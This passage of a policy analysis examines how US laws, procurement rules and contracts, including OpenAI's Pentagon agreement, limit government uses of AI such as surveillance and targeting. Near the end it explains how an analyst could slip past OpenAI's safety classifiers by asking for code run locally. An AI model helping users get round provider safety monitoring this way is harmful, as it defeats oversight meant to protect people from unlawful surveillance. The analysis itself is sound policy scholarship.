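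| A spreadsheet formula that sets the size of a payment | Unclear. The act exempted spreadsheets, but perhaps only those with no material effect on anyone's benefits | Not covered, as a basic calculation |
| A score that flags applications for possible fraud | Covered | Covered if a statistical model produces the score, but probably not if fixed rules do |
| A chatbot that drafts decisions for a caseworker to sign | Covered, because the act included software that "supports" human decisions | Probably covered |

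The 2024 act met the most resistance over fraud scoring. New York's tax department has used a predictive system since 2003 to find suspicious returns, and credited it and other tools with stopping more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013. Former officials said in *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (Williams, 2024) that the act would have covered many of the department's automated rules. One of them, Argi O'Leary, said it would be unworkable for a person to check each result before the agency acts on it. That objection is reasonable for millions of tax returns, but another former official, Bill Comiskey, said employees already have the final say before the department issues a tax assessment. The legislature could have required human review at that stage and left the scoring alone.

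The law covers statistical models but currently exempts preset rules. A preset rule that flags every applicant who has moved twice in a year can do as much harm as a model that has learned the same pattern.

An agency could argue that the definition doesn't cover the chatbot because the caseworker who signs the letter makes the decision. The Manhattan Institute considers that reading possible but expects cautious agency lawyers to reject it. The lawyers would probably be right, because a draft denial can easily influence the outcome. If the definition covers the chatbot, the agency may not transfer the drafting from its employees to the software. But nothing left in the LOADinG Act requires anyone to read the draft before the agency sends it. Applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those granting a right to a hearing.

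There is little evidence on compliance in New York. In April 2025 the state comptroller reported that the state had no working inventory of its AI systems, more than a year after it had adopted a policy on their use. The Manhattan Institute searched court and labor board decisions and found no formal dispute under the job protections, though such cases often take a year or more to become public.

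### Free trials and software updates

A ban on acquisition works best when a tool costs enough to need a contract. Before San Francisco departments start buying information technology, they must certify to the purchasing office that they have checked whether the surveillance ordinance applies. An official outside the police department sees the request before any officer has the tool, so the city gets early notice that a use ban would not provide. Once the police own the software, an officer can violate a use ban in seconds and may leave no trace in the case file. Miami police used facial recognition to arrest protesters and wrote in their reports only that they had identified them by "investigative means".

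Free trials bypass purchasing review. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, offered trials to individual officers, who needed only an email address. San Francisco's ordinance covers tools acquired without payment, but a trial produces no purchase order, so the city depends on the officer to report it. A ban on use applies from the first search. Violations are no easier to detect, but the officer can't argue that the city never acquired anything.

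Software updates are even harder for an acquisition ban to cover. Suppose the police bought a video storage system in 2018 and the supplier adds face search to it in 2027. The police have bought nothing new, so a ban on purchases alone wouldn't apply. San Francisco's ordinance would, because it bans the use of facial recognition and requires approval for any new use of an existing tool.

San Francisco also had to relax its ban on acquisition, because many ordinary phones recognize their owner's face and the 2019 ordinance made it unlawful for departments to obtain them. The city now allows departments to buy products with built-in face recognition if they state in writing that they are not buying them for that feature, that it comes as standard, that they need the other functions for essential work and that no version without it is available. The ban on using the feature still applies.

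Enforcing a use ban requires records of who searched for what. San Jose's privacy office reviews access logs for the police department's license plate readers. San Francisco's police checked their own plate database in May 2026 and found 299 searches that the regional intelligence center had run over about a year for federal or out-of-state agencies. They then cut off the center's access (Zhou, 2026, *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*). The police could find these searches because the database was theirs. But when a San Francisco officer asks another town to search for a face, the other town keeps the log, and San Francisco's auditors have no power to demand it.

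## Procurement rules on suppliers, products and testing

Federal procurement rules generally set conditions on suppliers, products or agency procedures. Unlike San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, they rarely forbid a use outright. A supplier exclusion bars the government from buying from certain companies. A product requirement sets standards the software must meet. Under a process requirement, the agency must do something, such as run a test, before it buys a system or switches it on.

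For the Army's target-recognition tool, an exclusion could bar the supplier from building it on a Chinese model, and a process requirement could make the Army test it in fog. Neither would limit what soldiers fire at after they receive the tool, but a product requirement could if it obliged the defense firm to build software that never marks a person as a target.

### Huawei, ZTE and the camera makers

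Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA set the pattern for later AI exclusions. It covers equipment from five Chinese companies, and the law-firm guide *Section 889 of the 2019 NDAA is Looming* lists them as Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Morrison Foerster's *New Rule Implementing NDAA Prohibition* explains that Part A of the ban, which took effect in August 2019, forbids agencies to buy the equipment or any system that contains it as a "substantial or essential component".

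Part B followed a year later and is much broader. According to JD Supra, it forbids agencies to contract with a company that uses the equipment, whether or not the company uses it for government work. If a firm sells boots to the Army and runs its office network on a Huawei router, Part A lets the Army buy the boots, but Part B forbids the purchase until the firm replaces the router. Before the rule came out, the defense industry association NDIA warned in *What is Section 889?* that "use" might even cover a contractor whose internet provider has Huawei equipment.

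The agencies that wrote the Part B rule estimated that contractors would spend more than $10 billion on it in the first year. Companies that had never sold anything to the government also had to search their networks, because their customers sold to it. According to GAO, the agencies finished the rule so late, partly because of the pandemic, that they put it into force without the usual 60 days' notice. The office of the director of national intelligence gave the Pentagon a temporary waiver and later extended the waivers to the end of fiscal 2022, as PubKGroup's *Agencies, Contractors Get More Time to Purge Chinese-Made Telecom Gear* reported.

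Compliance depends largely on what contractors report about themselves. A company must state whether it uses the equipment and must alert the government if it finds any during the contract, according to the official flyer *Section 889 Implementation*. The rule requires a "reasonable inquiry" but not an audit. In November 2020 the Department of Defense gave its contracting officers an automated tool for looking up these statements. The tool saves time but doesn't show whether a statement is true. In 2023 the General Services Administration's inspector general found that vendors were still offering prohibited items through the agency's main purchasing catalog. The agency had relied too heavily on the vendors' own certifications.

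### DeepSeek

Congress applied a narrower version of this ban to AI in section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The section gave the defense secretary 30 days to order covered AI removed from the Pentagon's systems and devices.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the enacted text, which requires the Pentagon to remove only AI developed by DeepSeek, by the Chinese firm High Flyer, or by entities that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. For other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain US government lists, the defense secretary only had to "consider" guidance excluding AI that poses a national security risk. The section therefore doesn't exclude other Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, unless the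 secretary acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the ban as extending to systems from all four countries, which is broader than the enacted text.

Contractors may not use the banned AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but they can still use DeepSeek for their commercial customers, which a rule like Part B would have prevented. Section 6604 of the same act bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

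The secretary can waive section 1532 case by case for research, for national security testing, for counterterrorism and other military operations, or for "mission critical functions". The last two grounds are very broad. The section sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the secretary to tell Congress. The secretary must take steps to reduce the risk, but only those the secretary considers necessary.

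A banned model is also harder to recognize than a banned router. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download a model, train it further and sell it under another name. Section 1532 covers "successor" AI developed by DeepSeek, but it's unclear whether that includes a copy retrained by an American company. A contracting officer offered such a copy may be unable to tell where it came from unless the seller discloses it.

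Even if the exclusion works perfectly, it treats all uses alike. Pentagon staff may not use DeepSeek even to summarize a cafeteria survey. The section places no limit on American models, including any used to pick targets. Exclusions that officials impose themselves, such as the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, also don't distinguish between uses.

### Testing and review of high-impact AI

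The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the main process requirements for civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memo M-25-21 applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that many uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefits fraud and controlling vehicles that could seriously injure people.

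An agency must test such a system before deploying it and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review. It must also train the operators, monitor the results, provide human oversight, take feedback from users and the public, and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

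It is much harder to avoid this definition by adding a human to the process than it is to avoid the definitions of autonomous weapons. Software used to deny benefits remains high-impact even if an official approves every denial. But an agency can argue that the software's output is only one factor among many and so not a "principal basis" for the decision. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Small pilots of limited duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

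Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

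Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Those decisions may well be correct, since office assistants are seldom used to decide anyone's rights, but the agency that wants the tool makes the decision. If OMB presumes that kind of use to be high-impact, the agency must publish a summary of its reasons for deciding otherwise, but it doesn't need outside approval. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventories by the time of the report. Homeland Security's immigration agents were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs.

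OMB director Russell Vought issued the companion memo on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, to replace a Biden-era one. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to older contracts renewed since then. Before choosing a supplier, an agency must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable", and the contract must let it keep testing afterwards. When the agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself and should keep that data from the supplier, so that the supplier can't tune the system to pass.

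M-25-22 only encourages some of the terms that would be most useful after a purchase. Agencies may, for example, require a supplier to restore an older version of the software if a new one performs worse. They should also "consider" requiring notice before the supplier adds AI features. Such notice would help with the problem San Francisco faced, where an update could add face search to a system the police already owned.

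Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons and military command systems. M-25-21 lists attacks that could seriously injure people among its high-impact uses, but it does not cover the Army's target-recognition tool because of this exemption.

### "Woke AI" and the Energy Department's clause

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", became a product requirement for large language models. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, tells agencies how to apply the order. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and must show "ideological neutrality". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see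 them.

The memo covers every language model that an agency buys, for any purpose. It too exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The seller must supply the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. The agency therefore learns before buying which uses the developer forbids, but the memo does not require it to follow the policy.

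The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, contains a standard clause that is stricter than memo M-26-04. The memo forbids developers to encode partisan judgments on purpose, but the clause requires that the system by default "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." A supplier could breach the clause unintentionally. Read literally, the clause could also conflict with truth-seeking, because a correct answer that vaccines do not cause autism disfavors a viewpoint.

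The supplier must test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible. These are two prompts that differ in only one detail, such as the party of the politician they mention. The supplier must repeat its checks at least once a year, unless the government sets another schedule, and warn the department before material changes to the model. If the department finds a serious violation, it sends a notice and sets a deadline for a fix. A supplier that misses the deadline can lose payment for the affected work, receive a bad performance record or lose the contract. The department can also suspend particular functions of the system.

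In one paragraph of the clause, the supplier acknowledges that the AI's output is "advisory only" and agrees not to present it as replacing human judgment in government decisions with legal or significant effects. This restricts only the supplier, so an Energy Department official who approved the software's recommendations without reading them would not violate it.

The clause also leaves out a large part of the department because it does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories. The department said it excluded these contracts because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and it promised further guidance.

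### False Claims Act liability

M-26-04 tells agencies to describe these requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, which could expose suppliers to liability under the False Claims Act as well as a cancelled contract. Under the Act, a company that makes a false claim for federal money knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a supplier's own engineers could bring a case even if the agency was satisfied with the product. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises vendors to review the new clauses carefully to reduce their legal exposure.

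In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), however, the Supreme Court ruled that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether it is material, but not decisive. If the government knows about a violation and still pays in full, that is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that receives poor bias results every year and keeps paying would weaken any later case.

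A single slanted answer would also be a poor basis for a suit, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as neutral. False paperwork would be a much better basis. For example, if a supplier's prompt-pair tests showed that its model refuses to criticize one party's leaders, and the supplier removed those results from the summary it sent the department, a court could compare the test results with the summary without deciding what neutrality means. A contractor that falsely states it uses no Huawei equipment runs the same kind of risk of being sued.

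Agencies face no comparable liability for skipping their own tests. If an agency ignores M-25-21, OMB can press it to stop using the AI system, but the memo does not provide for fines.

### The Pentagon's own standards

Congress included a product requirement and a process requirement for military AI in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security standards covering threats such as insiders, poisoned training data and tampering. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the standards will apply to suppliers only once the Pentagon amends its contract rules or takes "similar action". When writing the standards, officials must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that officials will give security much weight, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed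 wins".

Under Section 1533, the Pentagon's planned framework for assessing its AI models must include standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. This requirement excludes systems still in research or testing and those with few users, so a small unit's targeting tool could be exempt both before and after it is fielded.

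| Rule | AI covered | In force? | If someone fails to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | High-impact uses, outside national security systems | Yes | The agency must stop using the AI |
| M-25-22 | Most purchased AI, outside national security systems and common commercial products | Yes | No stated penalty for the agency |
| M-26-04 | Purchased language models, outside national security systems | Until December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise | The supplier can lose payment or the contract |
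| Section 1532 | DeepSeek and High Flyer models | Yes | No stated penalty, but a contractor could lose its contract |
| Section 1513 | AI that Pentagon contractors develop, deploy, store or host | For suppliers, only once the Pentagon applies the standards | Depends on the contract terms |
| Section 1533 | Major Pentagon systems | Framework due in June 2027 | Congress can ask questions at required briefings |

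### Europe's voluntary clauses

A group of procurement experts supported by the European Commission published model AI contract clauses for public buyers in 2023 and updated them in March 2025. The clauses build on terms that Amsterdam had developed for its own contracts. The longer version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. In it, the supplier promises to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and help the buyer explain the system's decisions. A lighter version covers other AI.

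These clauses are more detailed than M-25-22, which mostly lists the subjects a contract must address and leaves each agency to write the terms. But European buyers do not have to use them. The clauses also do not cover matters such as price or liability, so they have to be part of a fuller contract. There seems to be no public count of the contracts that include them, so it is hard to tell whether they have changed what governments buy.

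### AI that arrives without a procurement

All these rules assume that officials know they are buying AI. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities and found that officials often do not know this. Cities also acquired AI without formal bidding, through routes such as purchases too small to require it, free tools and new features in software they already had. In these cases, a city may have no chance to ask the questions it wrote for bidders.

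Federal agencies have a similar problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four agencies. The General Services Administration had bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer service chatbot that no one had requested. GAO found that agencies can get upgrades faster when vendors initiate them. But the contract may then lack terms for AI, which leaves the agency poorly protected if the system becomes less reliable over time.

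M-25-22 widens this gap by exempting common commercial products that merely contain AI. OMB's example is a word processor that suggests text. The exemption is sensible for spelling correction, and without it agencies would have to review nearly every program they own. But a word processor can now also summarize an applicant's file for a caseworker, and the agency may have received that feature in a routine update.

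### Shaping design before deployment

Supporters argue that procurement rules can influence AI earlier than any ban on use. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, makes this case in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Engineers choose a system's training data and its means of human control early, and changing them later is expensive. Allenhöfer therefore argues that governments should exclude bids that cannot meet the laws of war and give extra credit for features such as explainability. The contract should also require the supplier to accept new legal reviews and make changes when the software evolves. If several large buyers demanded the same features, companies might build them into everything they sell.

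Section 889 supports part of this argument, because one buyer's rule led companies with no government business to search their networks for Huawei equipment. But finding routers of a particular brand is much easier than deciding whether a soldier has enough control over a weapon.

The claim is also weaker for the large models that many new tools are built on. Developers have usually finished these models before an agency asks for bids, and federal policy now tells agencies to buy commercial products where possible. M-26-04 acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, its chances of changing the product depend on the developer's cooperation. The Army has more influence over the defense firm that builds its target-recognition tool on such a model, and could require the tool to record how long a soldier looked at each target before approving it. Investigators would then have evidence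 about the two-second approvals that the autonomous weapons bills permit.

Someone in the Army would still have to write that requirement and test the result. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Pentagon, reported limited access to technical experts. Staff on one Veterans Affairs project struggled to decide how to compare bids. The agencies were also learning little from one another. GAO found that four of them, including the Pentagon, did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, though they agreed to start doing so.

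Pentagon policy has moved the other way. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 commentary, describes how Hegseth, in his strategy memo, treats testing, security approvals and contracting procedures as obstacles and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive them. The memo also makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for choosing AI but gives contracting officers no method for judging it. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs have left fewer people who could develop one.

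Congress has also loosened some checks. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) that the defense bill then pending would cut back both testing requirements and the cost data that companies must disclose. The final act raised the contract values at which several pricing and accounting rules apply, according to Wilson, and amended or repealed 86 provisions of earlier defense acts to speed up purchasing.

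## Contract clauses that limit or free government use

If neither Congress nor the agency has set a rule for a use of AI, the supplier's terms may be the only written limit on it. Most AI companies publish an acceptable use policy, a list of things customers may not do with their models. Whether that policy binds a government customer depends mainly on how the government bought the model.

### Four routes into a contract

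A use restriction enters a contract most easily when an agency buys a model as a commercial product under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explains that Part 12 limits the agency's power to demand terms that other customers don't get. Negotiations therefore start from the supplier's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the supplier has to agree and often charges extra. If the Army bought a model this way and the policy barred its use in weapons, that ban would bind the Army unless it had negotiated an exception.

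Agencies often acquire AI without negotiating the terms themselves. An agency may receive AI features as an upgrade to its office software, under the old license. Or it may order from the catalog of contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) has already negotiated, in which case it inherits the terms GSA accepted and generally cannot override a use restriction.

A negotiated contract under FAR Part 15 gives the agency much more room to write its own terms on use, data and transparency, but it takes longer, so agencies often avoid it for AI. Under either part of the FAR, a supplier that believes the agency broke the terms can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act.

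In an Other Transaction (OT) agreement, the agency can push for broad rights and the supplier can push for restrictions. The supplier can use the Act's disputes procedure only if the agreement includes it.

A developer is in the weakest position when its model is built into another company's product, like the Army's target-recognition tool. If soldiers use the tool in a way the developer's license forbids, the developer can generally complain only to the defense firm that holds the license, which has little reason to confront the Army. Anthropic had its own OT agreement with the Pentagon, but the military also used its model Claude on classified networks inside Maven, the targeting system sold by Palantir.

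### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" order

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the "any lawful use" clause the Pentagon's standard in his AI strategy memo, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates to January 9. He gave the under secretary for research and engineering 180 days, until July 8, to put the clause into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) interpreted this to mean AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one written for AI.

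The memo also tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. On that reading, a model that refuses a lawful request because of its developer's safety policy is unsuitable even if the contract doesn't restrict use.

It is unclear how far the Pentagon has carried out the order. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in February, and *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said in October that deals with other AI companies appear to give the department more control over how it uses their models. A standard clause for the whole department would be stronger evidence than these separate deals. The Pentagon did issue contract templates on October 20, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes them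 as implementing the White House's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

An "any lawful use" clause takes away a supplier's right to forbid a use. President Trump went further in a national security memorandum on June 5, which is aimed at the supplier's practical ability to stop that use. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), military and intelligence agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the agencies rely on. Officials must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

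### GSA's clause for civilian agencies

GSA tried to bring the same standard to civilian purchasing. Its March draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model. Oddly, the supplier would have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked a lawful request, but could arguably have left alone a model that had learned to refuse the same request in training.

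The draft would also have made it hard for suppliers to notice forbidden uses, because it limited human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. The clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier policy, though the parties to an individual order could have agreed to change the license.

GSA dropped the broad license in June after strong objections from industry. The second draft limited government use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

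GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19. According to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Will does not mention a return of the "any lawful" license among the changes since June, so the final clause probably keeps the narrower version.

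The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the June license survived, a supplier's use restriction stops applying mainly when it conflicts with the work the contract describes. Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer farmers' questions about loans. The supplier's ban on using it to identify protesters would still apply, because the contract doesn't cover that use. If the agency instead bought a model to analyze video of crowds, the same ban would conflict with the contract and probably not apply.

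Other changes favor the government. It may now suspend its use of a model at any time, while the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed performance problems. The supplier must also report, within seven days, any material change that substantially weakens the model's safety guardrails.

The final clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. Tillipman, who had proposed a similar test, welcomed the definition for clarifying which information needs protection (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The protection is sensible, but it covers the records that a supplier would want to check for forbidden uses.

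### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would accept "any lawful use" only with two exceptions. Only parts of the agreement's text are public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several paragraphs and lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI did not disclose whether the deal was an OT agreement, a FAR contract or something else.

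The quoted terms let the department use the model "for all lawful purposes". Most of the limits that follow refer to existing law or policy. For example, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the US government says need not mean manual control. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the policy never requires human control in that sense, in which case this limit would forbid very little.

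The government could also change the policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. But that phrase does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted. That language gives a version date only for Directive 3000.09, and only in a sentence on testing. The sentence on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. Washington Technology notes that the effect depends on unpublished wording, such as whether the contract adopts the rules "as in effect on" a particular day.

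If the agreement effectively freezes Directive 3000.09 at its 2023 text, that would be one of its most valuable terms. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive, and OpenAI could hold the department to the 2023 text even if the new one were looser. The department could still change how it interprets the 2023 text.

OpenAI amended the surveillance terms within days, after employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic and some users boycotted the company. TechRadar quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as acknowledging that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. The March 2 amendment states that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It adds that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including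 with "commercially acquired" personal data.

### A search that picks up Americans

Suppose an Army command wants to find people who supply a militia abroad. It buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks OpenAI's model to list every phone that was at a certain warehouse, and where each one usually is at night. The model lists 60 phones, three of which are at houses in Ohio most nights. An analyst picks one of the three and asks the model where that phone has been over the past six months.

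| Wording | Search for warehouse visitors | Follow-up on the Ohio phone |
|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes" | Allowed if the law permits it | Allowed if the law permits it |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information" (February) | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| "intentionally" and "deliberate" (March) | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| "Consistent with applicable laws" (March) | Changes nothing | Could make it lawful use again |
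| "as they exist today" | Matters only if the law changes | Matters only if the law changes |

The law on purchased location data is unsettled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant before the government could get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to data an agency buys. Under a contract term that allows "all lawful purposes", the department would act on its own interpretation of the law before a court settled the question.

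The February wording had two gaps. It covered only "private information", which did not rule out personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also barred only "unconstrained" monitoring, so the Army could argue that almost any internal rule, such as deleting the records after a year, made the follow-up acceptable. The March amendment closes the first gap by naming commercially acquired data, so the analyst can no longer defend the follow-up by pointing out that the Army paid for the records.

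The word "intentionally" separates the two requests. The command was looking for warehouse visitors and found the Americans by accident, but the analyst chose to follow a phone that evidently belonged to someone living in Ohio. The case is harder if the command repeats the first search every week, because after the first list everyone involved knows that the search will pick out some Americans, even though that still isn't its purpose. The published terms do not settle whether knowing this makes the result intentional. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or controlling what happens to those results. Under the second approach, the system could hide the three Ohio phones until a lawyer approved their release.

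The amendment's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", are the most troublesome because they can be read in two ways. They could mean that the ban agrees with the law, which would forbid the follow-up. They could also limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, which would allow the follow-up whenever the Pentagon considers it lawful. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favors leaving interpretation to the Pentagon. The sentence on purchased data is a good argument for the first reading, because it would add little if the ban covered only illegal surveillance.

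Freezing the contract's legal standard would matter if Congress expressly authorized such purchases next year, because OpenAI could argue that the Army still had to meet the older standard. If Congress instead banned the purchases, the ban would bind the Army whatever the contract allowed.

The answer would be much simpler if the National Security Agency (NSA) ran the search. According to OpenAI, the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the same. It is easier to check who used a model than why they used it. But the two sentences of new contract language OpenAI published do not contain this promise. An ordinary Army command with its own intelligence staff also may not count as an intelligence agency.

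### Remedies after the fact

Tillipman's argument about enforcement begins with who interprets the contract first. When a limit refers to existing law, the government decides what the law allows and acts on that decision. If OpenAI considered the weekly search a breach, it would have several remedies, but most would affect the Army only after it had the list.

If OpenAI found out about the search, it would start by objecting. It could write to the contracting officer or complain privately to senior officials. Complaining publicly has become riskier since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the appeals court's decision to uphold that exclusion could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes. Going to Congress has also become harder. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, a November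 20 executive order requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their executive-branch work and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

If the objection failed, OpenAI could use the disputes process. Under a FAR contract, it would file a claim with the contracting officer, who works for the agency that ran the search. It could then appeal the officer's decision to a board or a court. This might take months or years, and the company would normally have to keep providing the model in the meantime. Under an OT agreement, it would have whatever process it had negotiated.

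If OpenAI won, it would usually receive money, but the sum could be tiny because one more search costs it almost nothing. The three phone owners in Ohio have more to lose, but they never signed the contract and may never hear of the search. OpenAI generally could not sue over someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, as Washington Technology points out, but under the contract it could claim that the department broke a promise made to OpenAI.

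Termination is a stronger threat, but the government can end a FAR contract for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, while suppliers have no equivalent general right. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the department violated the terms, but it has not published the notice periods or the procedure. Termination would also withdraw the model from every user, including thousands who had not broken the terms, so the company would hesitate to do it over a violation involving three phones.

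The government might also keep using a model after its vendor objects. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. She concludes from all this that Congress and the courts should decide issues such as domestic surveillance.

The argument about timing is strong, but a late remedy can still deter. Courts usually rule on illegal searches after the police have made them, yet police departments still train officers to avoid such searches. These contracts are weak because the likely penalty for the government is so small. A term that imposed a large fixed payment for each forbidden search, or required a report to Congress, would make a department lawyer more cautious even though it took effect afterwards. An agency that insists on "any lawful use" would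 be unlikely to accept such a term.

### Controls that work in advance

OpenAI says it does not depend on the contract alone to enforce its limits. It provides the model only through the cloud, on systems where it runs its own "safety stack", meaning the filters and monitoring around the model. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers by type, which OpenAI can update. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers also work alongside the military users.

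In the Ohio case, a classifier could detect U.S. home addresses in the answer and block it before the analyst saw them. No court or contracting officer would need to act. Tillipman accepts that these controls may be the deal's most meaningful protection, because they can prevent a use that contract remedies would only address later.

A classifier can check only what passes through it. The analyst could ask the model to write a program that groups phone records by location, then run it on an Army computer. Because the phone records would never reach OpenAI's servers, the classifier would receive what looks like a routine coding request. The classifier also cannot determine whether a court has approved surveillance of a particular American, so it would sometimes block lawful work.

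The cloud restriction has a similar gap for weapons. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require running the model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. That is true of a drone that has to keep flying after it loses its connection, but software in a command center could use a cloud model to choose targets and send fire orders to an artillery crew. To prevent that use, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the wording about human control.

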